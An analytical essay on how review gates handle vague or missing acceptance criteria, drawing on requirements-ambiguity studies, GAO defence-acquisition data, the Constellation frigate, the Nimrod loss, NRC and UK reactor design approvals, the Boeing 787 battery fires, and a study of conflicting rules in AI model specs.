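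The requirements were ambiguous. Three experienced professionals who didn't know the project spent two and a half days on a sample of 102, each writing down what they thought every requirement meant. When they compared their interpretations, all three agreed on 36 requirements, had two interpretations of 41, and had three different interpretations of the other 25.

The researchers next traced the causes of 40 serious issues from the testers' list. They had chosen five of these because ambiguity looked like the cause, so the sample should, if anything, have overstated how often ambiguity was to blame. Only one of the 40 came from ambiguity. In 27 cases the contractor accepted that it had made an implementation error, and in five there was no requirement at all.

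The exception was a requirement that batch jobs finish "within a reasonable time frame". The contractor spent roughly 550 hours making them faster, and it was still unclear what speed the customer would accept. The requirement is clearly about speed but sets no limit, so extra work can't show that the system meets it.

The other ambiguous requirements did little harm because the contractor knew from the start that the specification was unclear and held workshops with the customer to go through it. The project had set aside 180 of its 40,000 hours for these workshops. De Bruijn and Dekkers think the most dangerous case is when an engineer settles on one reading without noticing that there is another.

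Philippo, Heijstek, Kruiswijk and colleagues (2013) found similar results in a larger study, *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*. Across 40 industrial projects, they found no correlation between the ambiguity of a project's requirements and its success. Their root-cause analysis also indicated that ambiguity did not produce more defects in the test phase. After interviewing experts, they listed nine factors that make ambiguity more or less risky.

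These results count against the idea that vague wording usually ruins a project, but we can learn less from them about review gates. With 40 projects, a correlation weaker than about 0.3 wouldn't reach the usual standard of statistical significance, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. The number of defects found in testing is also a poor measure of misunderstandings that testers share with developers. Most importantly, an unhappy customer will eventually complain about a misread requirement, while a dangerous system that passes its review may show no sign of trouble until there is an accident.

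Experiments on the wording of specifications have found small effects. Textbooks advise against the passive voice, as in "all transaction details shall be obtained from the Statement Database", because it omits who obtains them. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) notes that this advice lacked empirical support and that some evidence even went against it.

*A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024), by Frattini and colleagues, describes two earlier studies. In a controlled experiment by Femmer and colleagues, university students turned requirements into a domain model, a diagram of the things in a system and how they relate. Students who worked from passive sentences missed more of the relations, but not significantly more of the actors or objects. In the other study, domain experts judged whether individual sentences were problematic. They generally had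 no trouble with the passive ones, because nearby text often supplied the missing information.

If a specification doesn't say who performs an action, reviewers can work it out from context, because the author knew and probably mentioned it elsewhere. They are much less likely to find a limit that nobody has chosen. A specification can therefore pass every grammar check and still give a review board nothing to measure the system against.

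### Does a late fix cost many times more?

Many engineers would say that a vague requirement causes extra work even when somebody catches it, because the effort needed to fix it rises steeply as a project goes on. *Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality* (2024) gives the usual reasoning, which is that rewriting an ambiguous sentence takes far less time than rebuilding a feature based on a misunderstanding.

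The classic figures for the cost of fixing errors late come from Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which drew on large systems at IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and the defence contractor TRW. On his curve for large projects, the cost rises about a hundredfold before delivery, while his curve for small projects is flatter. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the evidence behind such claims and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm. They found only nine sources based on real project data, four of which Boehm had used. A 2004 report on NASA projects by Stecklein and colleagues included a table of nine supposed studies of the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data. The other entries included invented examples and a pen-and-paper exercise.

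They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers on these projects logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The table compares Boehm's ratios for requirements defects with the newer median times.

| When the team removes a requirements defect | Boehm's relative cost | Median time in the 171 projects |
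|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 1 | 13 minutes |
| Design inspection | 5 | 9 minutes |
| Code inspection | 10 | 13 minutes |
| Testing | 50 | 33 minutes in integration tests, 24 in system tests |

The largest increase here is about two and a half times, and the times varied so widely that even this difference from the earlier phases was not statistically significant. The time taken by slow fixes also grew less than Boehm's figures would suggest. At the 90th percentile, a requirements defect took 42 minutes to fix at the requirements review and 126 minutes in system testing, three times as long.

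These projects were quite unlike a spacecraft programme, however. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method built around careful planning and early inspection, and two of the four authors worked for the institute that developed it. The data stop at delivery and do not separate serious defects from trivial ones. About a quarter of the fixes only changed documentation. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the old rule may still hold for very large systems, and that a bad early decision about the basic design of an aircraft carrier may cost too much to reverse.

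So it isn't safe to assume in general that the cost rises a hundredfold, or that it stays flat. The increase probably depends on how much of the system people have already built around the mistake. If the station's operator decides that 146.5 metres is too close, the contractor might change a line of software, or it might need bigger thrusters and a stronger frame to hold them.

The prospect of an expensive redesign gives a review board a strong reason to accept a generous reading of "a safe distance". Fix times leave out the worst outcome, in which nobody recognises the defect and so no time is spent fixing it.

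### Language models and vague rules

The documents that set out how AI models should behave, often called model specs, have a version of this problem. Developers use them to both train and judge their models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for cases where such rules conflict or don't cover the situation.

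The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three AI models write user requests in which an answer could not fully serve both values. The models also wrote versions in which the user leaned strongly towards one side. In one example, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had over 410,000 requests.

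Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered each request. For each one, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and scored all twelve answers on it. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these scores, using the larger of the figures for the two values. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

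Requests designed to force a conflict will produce more disagreement than everyday use does. Companies also give their models different rules, so disagreement among all twelve models doesn't show that any one spec is vague. Comparing only the five OpenAI models is a better test, because they came under the same published spec.

Three judging models, Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the full OpenAI spec and decided by majority whether each answer complied with it. All five OpenAI models failed on the same request 1.1% of the time in a random sample, and 5.1% of the time where their answers disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the spec, because if five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them. This seems right in some of the cases they examined. One rule told models to assume that users had good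 intentions while others told them to avoid harm, so when a request had both innocent and dangerous uses, both helping and refusing broke a rule. In other cases the models may simply have answered badly.

The disagreements among the judges are the closest match to a review panel with a vague criterion. All three saw the same answers and the same spec. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Two judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree on about half of them, while the actual pairs agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.42, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

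Claude 4 Sonnet was the strictest judge overall, but not in every case. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The answer left both out and contained no false statements about the remaining topics. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omission broke the rule on factual accuracy, while o3 judged the answer acceptable. In another case, o3 objected that an explanation of how banks assess loans gave financial advice without a disclaimer, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as educational. The researchers checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the spec rather than careless reading.

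Most of the study relies on a majority vote of the three judges. As in the signal detection model, a vote reduces the effect of one judge's unusual threshold, but it can't correct an interpretation that all three share. Models trained on much of the same text could well share a few interpretations.

The voting rule also greatly affected the result. On the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time when the judges decided by majority vote, and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer.

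## What happened when programmes passed gates with criteria missing?

Weapon programmes that pass a review without the required knowledge tend to finish later and cost more than programmes that have it. The best figures come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and has assessed the Pentagon's most expensive programmes every year since 2003. Its figures show a correlation, which is probably only partly causal.

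### Cost and schedule growth

GAO recommends that a programme have certain knowledge before each large commitment. For example, it should complete a preliminary design review before it starts development and release at least 90% of its design drawings by the critical design review. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) compares programmes that followed three of these practices with those that didn't.

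| Practice | Unit cost growth with it | Unit cost growth without it | Schedule growth with it | Schedule growth without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review before development | −13.1% | 33.6% | 11.6% | 46.3% |
| 90% of drawings by the critical design review | −5.5% | 45.1% | 10.3% | 50.3% |
| Test of an integrated prototype by the critical design review | not given | not given | 13.3% | 43.2% |

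GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2022) repeated the analysis with 27 programmes and found similar gaps. Unit cost growth was 36 percentage points lower in programmes with a timely preliminary design review, 49 points lower in those with timely drawings and 26 points lower in those with a timely prototype test. The gaps in schedule growth were between 31 and 46 points. GAO left out ships because shipbuilders measure progress differently.

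Twenty-seven programmes is a small sample, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) had only 17. In 2022, GAO still couldn't get statistically significant results for some practices because too few programmes had followed them. It also reported a favourable result for the fifth year in a row, but it was probably counting mostly the same programmes again, since the sample had grown by only three since 2021.

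Programme difficulty could explain much of the gap. Suppose 12 of the 27 programmes are easy and have no cost growth, while the other 15 are hard and their costs each grow by 50%. Ten of the easy programmes release their drawings on time, but only three of the hard ones do. Average cost growth is then 11.5% for programmes with timely drawings and 42.9% for the rest. The gap is 31 points, even though the timing of the drawings had no effect on any programme's cost.

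Cost growth also depends on the starting estimate. An estimate made after the preliminary design is finished is based on more information, so the programme may show less growth even if the weapon ends up costing just as much. This would still be a benefit of the review, because Congress would have a better idea of the price before committing to it.

In one contrary result from 2022, programmes that demonstrated their critical manufacturing processes on a pilot line before production had larger schedule growth than programmes that did not. GAO said it did not know why. Perhaps programmes that were already late had more time to set up a pilot line. If delays can affect which practices a programme follows, the favourable results are also harder to interpret.

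Some of the effect is probably real, because a builder who starts from unfinished drawings will have to redo some of the work. GAO's figures can't show how much of the effect is real.

Programmes rarely stop because knowledge is missing. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2023), only 8 of 26 programmes had released 90% of their drawings in time, and only 3 of 28 had demonstrated all their critical technologies in a realistic environment before starting development. Congress has made the preliminary design review a legal requirement, but 13 of 35 programmes still held it too late, though some of them may be older than the law.

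GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the average time to deliver a first usable capability has risen to over 12 years. It grades programmes on a newer list of practices, such as using digital models and delivering a basic version early, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table above.

GAO's criterion for drawings is also fairly crude. It is based on the number of drawings a programme has released, so a programme could meet it with poor ones.

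### The Constellation-class frigate

The US Navy had this problem with its Constellation-class frigate. It wanted a small warship quickly, so it chose to adapt a European frigate that was already at sea. In April 2020 it awarded Fincantieri Marinette Marine the contract for the first ship's detailed design and construction, with delivery due in April 2026. GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) describes what went wrong over the next four years.

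By law, the Secretary of the Navy had to certify to Congress that the ship's basic and functional design was complete. This stage of design fixes the steel structure and the routes for water, electricity and other services. Leading commercial shipbuilders finish it before they start to build, using a 3D model and reliable supplier data on the equipment's size, weight and power needs.

The Navy measured progress on the functional design mainly by counting documents. The shipbuilder had to produce 511 of them, including drawings, diagrams and specifications. The Navy scored each one as 50 to 75% complete on submission, whatever its quality. Navy engineers told GAO that some documents arrived largely unfinished and some had no design content. They thought the shipbuilder was trying to meet a contract deadline. The Navy still counted these documents as 50% complete, so reported progress on the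 whole design could have reached 50% even if every document had been empty.

The Navy was treating an entrance criterion, the submission of a document, as a success criterion.

Programme officials said that their measure gave a better view of progress than a count of approved documents. This is reasonable, because a count of approvals would give no credit for a drawing that needed one small correction. But partial credit is informative only if it depends on what is in the document.

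In July 2022 the shipbuilder was working through more than 170 critical comments from the Navy on one of the 26 documents that supported the structural design. The following month, after a production readiness review, the Secretary certified the design as complete and construction began. The programme office forecast that the functional design and the 3D model would both reach 100% by August 2023, a year after the certification.

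GAO accepted that the certification met the law, which required a complete design. Navy policy lets the official in charge of a shipbuilding programme choose how to measure design progress, so the Navy decided what counted as complete.

| Date | State of the programme |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The shipbuilder has built 3.6% of the first ship, against a planned 35.5% |
| October 2023 | The estimated weight is more than 10% above the June 2020 estimate |
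| October 2023 | The Navy has approved 15 of the 70 documents it considers most urgent |
| December 2023 | The shipbuilder forecasts delivery in December 2027, about 20 months late |
| February 2024 | The Navy has approved 168 of the 511 design documents |
| April 2024 | A Navy assessment adds 16 months, which moves delivery to 2029 |

The shipbuilder had also started building sections of the ship before their detailed design was finished. According to GAO, it then had to choose between expensive rework and waiting for the design, and by 2024 construction had practically stopped.

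In April 2024 the Navy told GAO that it was considering a lower speed requirement as one way to deal with the extra weight. This might have been a sensible trade, but the Navy would have been relaxing the requirement after learning that the ship might not meet it.

GAO recommended that the Navy base its measure more on document quality and use the revised measure before starting the second ship. The Navy agreed. In November 2025 John Phelan, then Secretary of the Navy, announced that the Navy would cancel the four ships the yard had not yet begun. Work on the first two continued.

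The measure was only one of several causes. The Navy had underestimated how hard it would be to adapt the European design, and GAO blames the weight growth partly on this. In Defense Daily's *Frigate Manager Says Design To Finish This Year*, the programme manager, Captain Andy Gold, gives the same reason for some of the delays. A better measure wouldn't have made the design easier to adapt, so the ship would probably have gained much of the weight anyway.

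Schedule pressure helps explain the empty documents. According to Breaking Defense, the contract gave the shipbuilder more profit for finishing early and could make it pay for delays. The contract also set a deadline for submitting each document. A builder under this pressure might submit unfinished work under any Navy scoring rule, but under a stricter one it would have gained nothing by doing so.

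The missing criterion did the most damage when the Navy decided to start building. Its engineers already knew that important documents were unfinished, because they had written the comments on them. If certifying the design had required approved documents, construction would have started later, and the Navy could have found the extra weight while the ship was still only a model. Weak independence probably contributed too, because the Navy chose the measure it used to judge its own programme.

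### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry (the Nimrod Review, published in 2009), said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the defence company BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The dangerous design features were decades old by then, so the safety case was a chance for all three organisations to find them before they caused an accident.

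In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave reported that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards on its list "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The company had listed the right hazard, H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot-air duct, but had not assessed it properly and had left it both open and unclassified. Because the two groups overlap, the share of hazards with something unfinished was at least 40% but below 70%.

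At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task and they could sign it off. The project team signed it off with QinetiQ's support. The Review found that neither had read the company's reports properly. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* also describes a ministry that accepted the work with little review or challenge.

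The ministry seems to have believed that the work was finished, so this wasn't a conditional approval. The ministry therefore had no reason to ask whether the aircraft could keep flying with hazards still open.

The project team later dealt with H73 by classing the risk of fire as tolerable, which the Review considered plainly wrong. By the time XV230 took off, the hazard that probably destroyed it had been on the list for about two years.

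A clear criterion could have helped at the handover. If the ministry had refused any safety case with an open hazard that could destroy the aircraft, H73 should have stopped the sign-off. But someone would have had to check the hazard list, and the people responsible hadn't read the reports. The later decision on H73 also suggests that a rule requiring them to close every hazard might only have led them to misclassify H73 sooner.

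Most of the Review's criticism concerns other failures. BAE Systems rushed the work, cut corners and made errors of fact, analysis and risk classification. It also misled its customer about how much it had finished. QinetiQ was supposed to provide an independent check and didn't. On this evidence, missing criteria contributed fairly little to the loss, much less than bad analysis and weak checking did. Schedule pressure may explain some of the rushed work, but it doesn't explain why the ministry's team and its adviser failed to read the reports.

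BAE Systems replied that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The company may be right, but that does little to defend the safety case, which had left a catastrophic fire hazard without a proper assessment.

The government's response was mostly about who does the checking. Ministers accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, and the Military Aviation Authority, a new regulator for military flying, began work in April 2010 (Military Aviation Authority, 2014). One of the four rejected recommendations would have renamed safety cases "risk cases".

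### A fighter with two immature technologies

The F-15EX fighter is a more encouraging example. The US Air Force started it in September 2020 under a faster set of rules, which give a programme up to five years to produce a prototype or deliver a system. The programme reported ten critical technologies. GAO reported in 2023 that eight were mature at the start and the other two matured during the programme.

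The Air Force received its first two aircraft in March and April 2021 and was flight testing by May. In September 2022 the programme entered the ordinary acquisition system at the production stage. By then it had mature technologies, a stable design, a proven production process and test results from an aircraft like the ones it would produce. The programme had started with two important questions open, but it answered both before the production gate.

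Like the frigate, the F-15EX was adapted from an existing design, in this case a fighter that the United States was already selling to foreign militaries. But the Air Force had two aircraft to test before the programme moved to production. When the Navy approved construction of the first frigate, it had only documents and an unfinished 3D model, and it had not yet demonstrated the ship's propulsion and machinery control systems.

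The F-15EX was probably an easy programme, like the 12 in the example above, so it can't show that leaving some questions open would work for a completely new weapon. GAO was also cautious, calling the programme an early indication that the faster rules can help when the system is already fairly mature.

The Navy did not require the contractor for the Orca, a large uncrewed submarine, to demonstrate that it was ready to build the prototypes. GAO reported in 2023 that the effort was more than three years late and at least $242 million over its expected cost, partly because of this decision.

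Many programmes under the faster rules also start with more unsolved problems than the F-15EX did. GAO found in 2026 that 18 of the 40 programmes that began under these rules between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies at the start. Nine programmes that began with several immature technologies had made only limited progress in maturing them. GAO recommended that programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the defence department agreed.

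## Can a reviewer approve now and settle the criteria later?

A reviewer can approve an unfinished system fairly safely if the approval lists every open item and someone independent can stop the project if any of them turns out badly. Nuclear and aviation regulators have formal procedures for this, with more safeguards than NASA's rule, which requires a plan and a date for each open item. None of the procedures below fully meets both conditions, though the British one comes close.

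### Approving a method for the missing parts of a reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to make its final safety decision on a reactor design late, when its staff could see details of the plant as built. Part 52 of its rules, issued in 1989, moved that decision earlier. A vendor now asks the NRC to certify a standard design, and a utility then applies for a combined licence to build and operate a plant that uses it. To get this early decision, the vendor must submit enough detail for the NRC to reach a final conclusion on every safety question about the design.

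Before loading fuel, the utility must use a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) to show that the plant matches the certified design. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, requires these items to be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the plant conforms. The ITAAC were meant for checking construction, and an NRC policy paper states that they are "not to be used to reach a final conclusion on any safety question".

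The first vendors to apply, General Electric and Combustion Engineering, left out detail that the staff normally reviewed. Taylor (1992) gave two main reasons in *Use of Design Acceptance Criteria During 10 CFR Part 52 Design Certification*. Some technology was changing so fast that it would be unwise to freeze the design years before anyone built a plant. In other areas, the vendors couldn't finish their calculations because nobody had bought or installed the components yet.

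Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations, proposed that the staff approve design acceptance criteria in place of the missing detail. These are limits, parameters, procedures and attributes that the finished design must satisfy. They would have to be measurable, testable or open to analysis by a method the NRC had already approved. They would be part of the ITAAC, so the licence holder would have to meet them before loading fuel. They would also have to be strict enough that any later detail that satisfied them would leave the staff's safety conclusion unchanged.

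He expected General Electric's advanced boiling water reactor to need such criteria in four areas: piping, radiation shielding and airborne radioactivity, the control room, and advanced instrumentation and controls.

Piping suits this approach best. A vendor that doesn't know which valves a utility will buy can't calculate the final stresses in the pipes, but it can describe the calculation and the limits, and the staff can check the method on sample analyses. When the utility later puts real components into the approved calculation, little is left to dispute.

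The control room is harder. The staff would fix a minimum set of alarms, displays and controls at certification. For the rest, they would first check only the design team's membership, qualifications and procedures, and tests on human operators would follow much later. For digital controls, the staff would review the functions as a block diagram and then inspect the development process in stages. Taylor conceded that these criteria would be "general in nature", because there was no detailed design and several designs could be acceptable. A qualified team can follow every procedure and still produce a confusing control room, so someone has to judge the finished result.

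### The advisory committee's objections

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts that advises the NRC, supported the idea in 1992 but wanted strict limits on it, according to ACRS's *Closure of Design Acceptance Criteria for New Reactors* (2010). The committee wanted the NRC to use such criteria only where the technology was still evolving or the information was unavailable "for good reason", and only if someone could write practical, technically unambiguous criteria. It also warned that the criteria could hide interactions between systems that a real design would reveal.

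That autumn, the committee complained that the staff and General Electric were overstating the argument about changing technology. An interim report, ACRS (1992), had already observed that writing unambiguous criteria without a design posed different problems in each of the four areas. The committee eventually accepted the approach for this reactor. NRC's *Final Report on the Use of Design Acceptance Criteria* (1994) thanks it for a report that found all four areas generally satisfactory.

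The dispute returned when utilities began applying for licences. In 2010 the NRC was actively reviewing 13 applications, and most of the open criteria for digital controls were due to be settled after licensing. The committee pointed to one criterion that required a failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic study of how parts might fail and what would follow. To pass, the licence holder needed only a report concluding that the analysis had been completed successfully, so a bad analysis would have passed as easily as a good one. The US Navy made a similar mistake when it gave partial credit for frigate documents that were empty.

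The committee also thought that vendors could provide more of the digital design. For example, they could show in a diagram how many independent channels would shut the reactor down, even if they didn't yet know which chips they would buy in ten years. Other properties, such as whether one channel's faults could spread to another, would be visible only in the finished system. In slides for a meeting with the commissioners, ACRS (2010) concluded that there were more of these criteria than necessary. After the committee found too little information on the digital controls of another design, the ESBWR, it obtained a commitment to add fuller descriptions and better criteria.

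In NRC's *Response to Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Letter* (2010), the staff replied that a criterion may look insufficient on its own but be sufficient when read with the design documents and technical reports behind it. This is plausible, since readers often resolve vague wording from context. But the inspector may be reading those documents many years after the people who approved the criterion have left. In *Response to the October 7, 2010, EDO Letter*, Abdel-Khalik (2010) accepted the staff's point only if they could show the links between each criterion and its supporting documents.

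Abdel-Khalik, who chaired the committee, also disagreed with the staff about who should check their work. The staff agreed that experts in each field should inspect the closure of these criteria, but wanted the committee to assess only the first use of the procedure. The committee wanted to assess at least the first few uses, because the first would be a pilot and the second would be the first to test the finished procedure.

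They disagreed about what closure involved. Abdel-Khalik considered it equivalent to the final review of a complete design under the old system. NRC slides on the inspection strategy list "Avoidance of another design review!!" as a challenge. The committee had the better argument. If the NRC certifies a design with parts missing, somebody has to review those parts when they exist, and that takes just as much work if it is called an inspection.

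### The AP1000 and the Vogtle plant

Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor used design acceptance criteria for its instrumentation, control room and piping. The staff accepted the criteria for the first two because Taylor's reasons applied and there were precedents. They accepted the criteria for piping because the design resembled the smaller AP600, for which Westinghouse had supplied enough detail. In *Phase 2 Pre-Application Review for AP1000 Passive Plant Design* (2002), ACRS went further and called the amount of detail "a business decision" as long as there was enough to resolve the safety questions. This was more relaxed than its position in 1992 or 2010.

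Westinghouse later had to finish more of the design to produce construction drawings and specifications for suppliers. According to a letter published by the NRC, the company's application to amend the certified design therefore relied less on design acceptance criteria, and the changes included closing four items on digital instrumentation. The NRC approved the amended design in December 2011. NRC slides list amending the certified design as one of three ways to settle the criteria. A utility could also settle them during its own licence application, or leave them for inspectors to check after it had the licence.

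The Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first to go through the whole Part 52 procedure. The NRC issued licences for two AP1000 reactors there in February 2012. In August 2022 it found that the first reactor had met all its acceptance criteria and allowed the operator to load fuel. Both reactors now generate power commercially.

Vogtle shows that a regulator can certify a design with gaps, license a plant and complete the remaining checks before it operates. It doesn't show that the NRC would have refused to let the plant operate if it had failed a criterion. By August 2022 construction had been going on for years, and the NRC would more likely have ordered the fault fixed and the check repeated. That can work well for a faulty pipe support. But if a control system's basic arrangement is flawed, the repair could be as expensive as the ones the commission's early verdict was supposed to prevent.

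### Interim acceptance in Britain

Britain began its generic design assessment in 2007. Like American certification, it lets a regulator examine a standard reactor design before anyone applies to build one at a particular site. The mid-2011 deadline came largely from the government's aims for energy security, according to World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* (2011). About halfway through, it became clear that the assessors couldn't resolve every technical issue by the deadline.

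The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) responded with a separate, weaker verdict. On 14 December 2011 it issued interim acceptances for the AP1000 and for the UK EPR, a reactor from the French companies EDF and Areva. Each came with a list of issues, 51 for the AP1000 and 31 for the UK EPR, that the designer had to resolve before ONR would consider final acceptance. The Environment Agency issued parallel interim statements on environmental matters.

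*Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the AP1000 Reactor* (Allars, 2011), the letter to Westinghouse, contains most of the safeguards. The interim acceptance would last ten years, and ONR granted it because Westinghouse's plans had persuaded it that all the issues could be resolved. ONR also stated its "current intent" not to allow safety-related construction of the nuclear island, the part of the plant that contains the reactor and its safety systems, until it had granted final acceptance. ONR could have changed this policy, but it also had the power to enforce it, because any builder would have needed both a site licence and ONR's consent. In its assessment summary, ONR also stated that the interim acceptance did not permit any additional construction work.

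Every open issue has a reference number in the list attached to the letter. The largest group, with ten issues, concerns control and instrumentation. Others cover fires inside the plant, an unfamiliar kind of steel and concrete wall, valves opened by an explosive charge, and the lessons of the Fukushima accident earlier that year. One is about the probabilistic safety analysis, Westinghouse's estimate of how likely various accidents are. The issue concerns the minimum equipment that must work to keep the reactor safe in each accident.

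The issues varied greatly in size. An issue such as *Completeness of the Human Factors Safety Case* could cover months or years of work. Nuclear Engineering International's *Westinghouse pauses at end of UK reactor generic design approval process* reported that Allars warned against using the totals to decide which reactor was further along. The article also gives a more useful comparison from July 2011, when ONR considered the resolution plans credible for all 31 UK EPR issues but only 46 of the 51 AP1000 issues.

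EDF and Areva finished in about a year. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Twelve more issues closed on UK EPR reactor design* (2012) announced that 30 issues were closed and only one remained before final acceptance. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Last issue with UK EPR reactor confirmed as closed* (2012) dates the decision on the last issue to 7 December 2012, and final acceptance followed within days. The batch of twelve closures could equally reflect a rush at the end or plans that were all due to finish that autumn, and the dates alone don't show which.

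The AP1000 took much longer. Westinghouse paused its work, restarted in 2014 and received final acceptance in March 2017, more than five years after the interim one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *AP1000 design acceptance confirmation* notes that the company submitted further safety documents and proposed more design changes. So the open issues led to changes in the reactor as well as more paperwork. Nobody has built an AP1000 in Britain, so the delay did not leave a plant half-finished.

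In December 2011, the NRC approved the amended AP1000 and ONR listed 51 unresolved issues with it. The two regulators ask for different evidence, and several of the British issues concerned how Westinghouse had presented its argument, so the 51 issues are not a count of faults that the NRC missed. But someone who knew only that both regulators had "accepted" the design that month would have had little idea how much work remained in Britain.

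### New criteria for the Boeing 787 battery

When existing aviation rules don't cover a new feature, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can write special conditions, which are extra requirements for one aircraft meant to give the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. The manufacturer must meet them before certification, so they are not in themselves a conditional approval. However, the FAA often leaves the manufacturer to propose how it will show compliance.

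Boeing told the FAA in 2004 that it intended to use lithium-ion batteries on the 787. The agency issued nine special conditions in place of its usual requirements for batteries. The first required cell temperatures and pressures to stay safe during any foreseeable charging or discharging, and after any failure of the charging or monitoring system that was not shown to be extremely remote. The second required the design to "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

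The second condition names a property and sets the limit at zero, but it doesn't specify which failures the manufacturer must consider or which test would be enough. According to a recommendation letter from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, Boeing and FAA representatives later testified that in interpreting the condition, they had considered only failures in which a cell vented with smoke and fire.

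Boeing estimated that a cell in the 787's battery would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its main battery failed. The whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours by then, according to NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

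At Boeing's rate, the expected number of failures in that time was

$$\lambda = \frac{52{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.0052.$$

If failures occur independently, the chance of two or more is about $\lambda^2/2$, or 1 in 74,000. Two events are too few to measure the true rate precisely, but even the low end of a 95% confidence interval is more than 40 times Boeing's figure, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

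GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the battery, did not test it under the most severe conditions possible in service, and the test battery differed from the final design. In one test during development, the battery box lacked the ground wire that it would have on the aircraft. The Japan Transport Safety Board (2014) thought this was very likely why the test did not lead to thermal runaway, an uncontrollable rise in temperature and pressure. Boeing then used the result to exclude internal short circuits from further testing in the safety assessment.

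Boeing also ruled out runaway spreading from one battery cell to the others. AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) reports that the company's assessment omitted the analysis and justification for ruling this out, so neither Boeing's engineers nor the FAA's examined the possibility properly. In Boston, the failure spread from one cell to the other seven.

The NTSB blamed the incident on Boeing, which failed to design for the worst effects of an internal short circuit, and on the FAA, which failed to notice this during certification. It also found that nobody could clearly trace each special condition through Boeing's assumptions to a method of showing compliance. It said this was probably one reason the FAA didn't see that it needed a test of thermal runaway. Abdel-Khalik had asked the NRC for this kind of tracing four years earlier.

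If the FAA had explicitly required a short-circuit test on the final battery, installed and grounded as on the aircraft, Boeing would have had a good chance of seeing the thermal runaway before it delivered any planes. But whoever wrote that requirement would have had to think of the ground wire. Requiring the test to match the aircraft's whole electrical configuration would have been safer than listing details to copy.

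The FAA grounded the American 787s after the second failure. In April 2013 it ordered airlines to install a modified battery before flying the planes again. Boeing had changed the battery to limit the worst effects of a short circuit, and had added a steel enclosure and a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The NTSB then sent 15 recommendations to the FAA, two to Boeing and one to GS Yuasa.

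### How the procedures compare

| | US design acceptance criteria | UK interim acceptance | 787 special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stayed open | Named parts of the design, some with only a process to follow | Numbered issues, with a plan for each | Which failures counted and how to test for them |
| When a later check could stop the project | Before fuel loading, with the plant built | Before safety-related construction of the nuclear island | Before certification, and by grounding afterwards |
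| Who decided that an item was closed | NRC staff, who had also approved the criteria | ONR and the Environment Agency | The FAA, from Boeing's assessment and tests that included GS Yuasa's |

The British procedure keeps the best record of open issues. Its list doesn't limit how difficult an issue can be, but it shows which issues exist and whether they are closed. American criteria for piping were probably tighter than most items on the British list, because the NRC had approved the calculation in advance, but its criteria for digital controls were looser. The 787's unanswered question was the most dangerous because nobody had listed it. The FAA believed that its set of conditions was complete, but whether the most important one was met depended on an assumption about short circuits.

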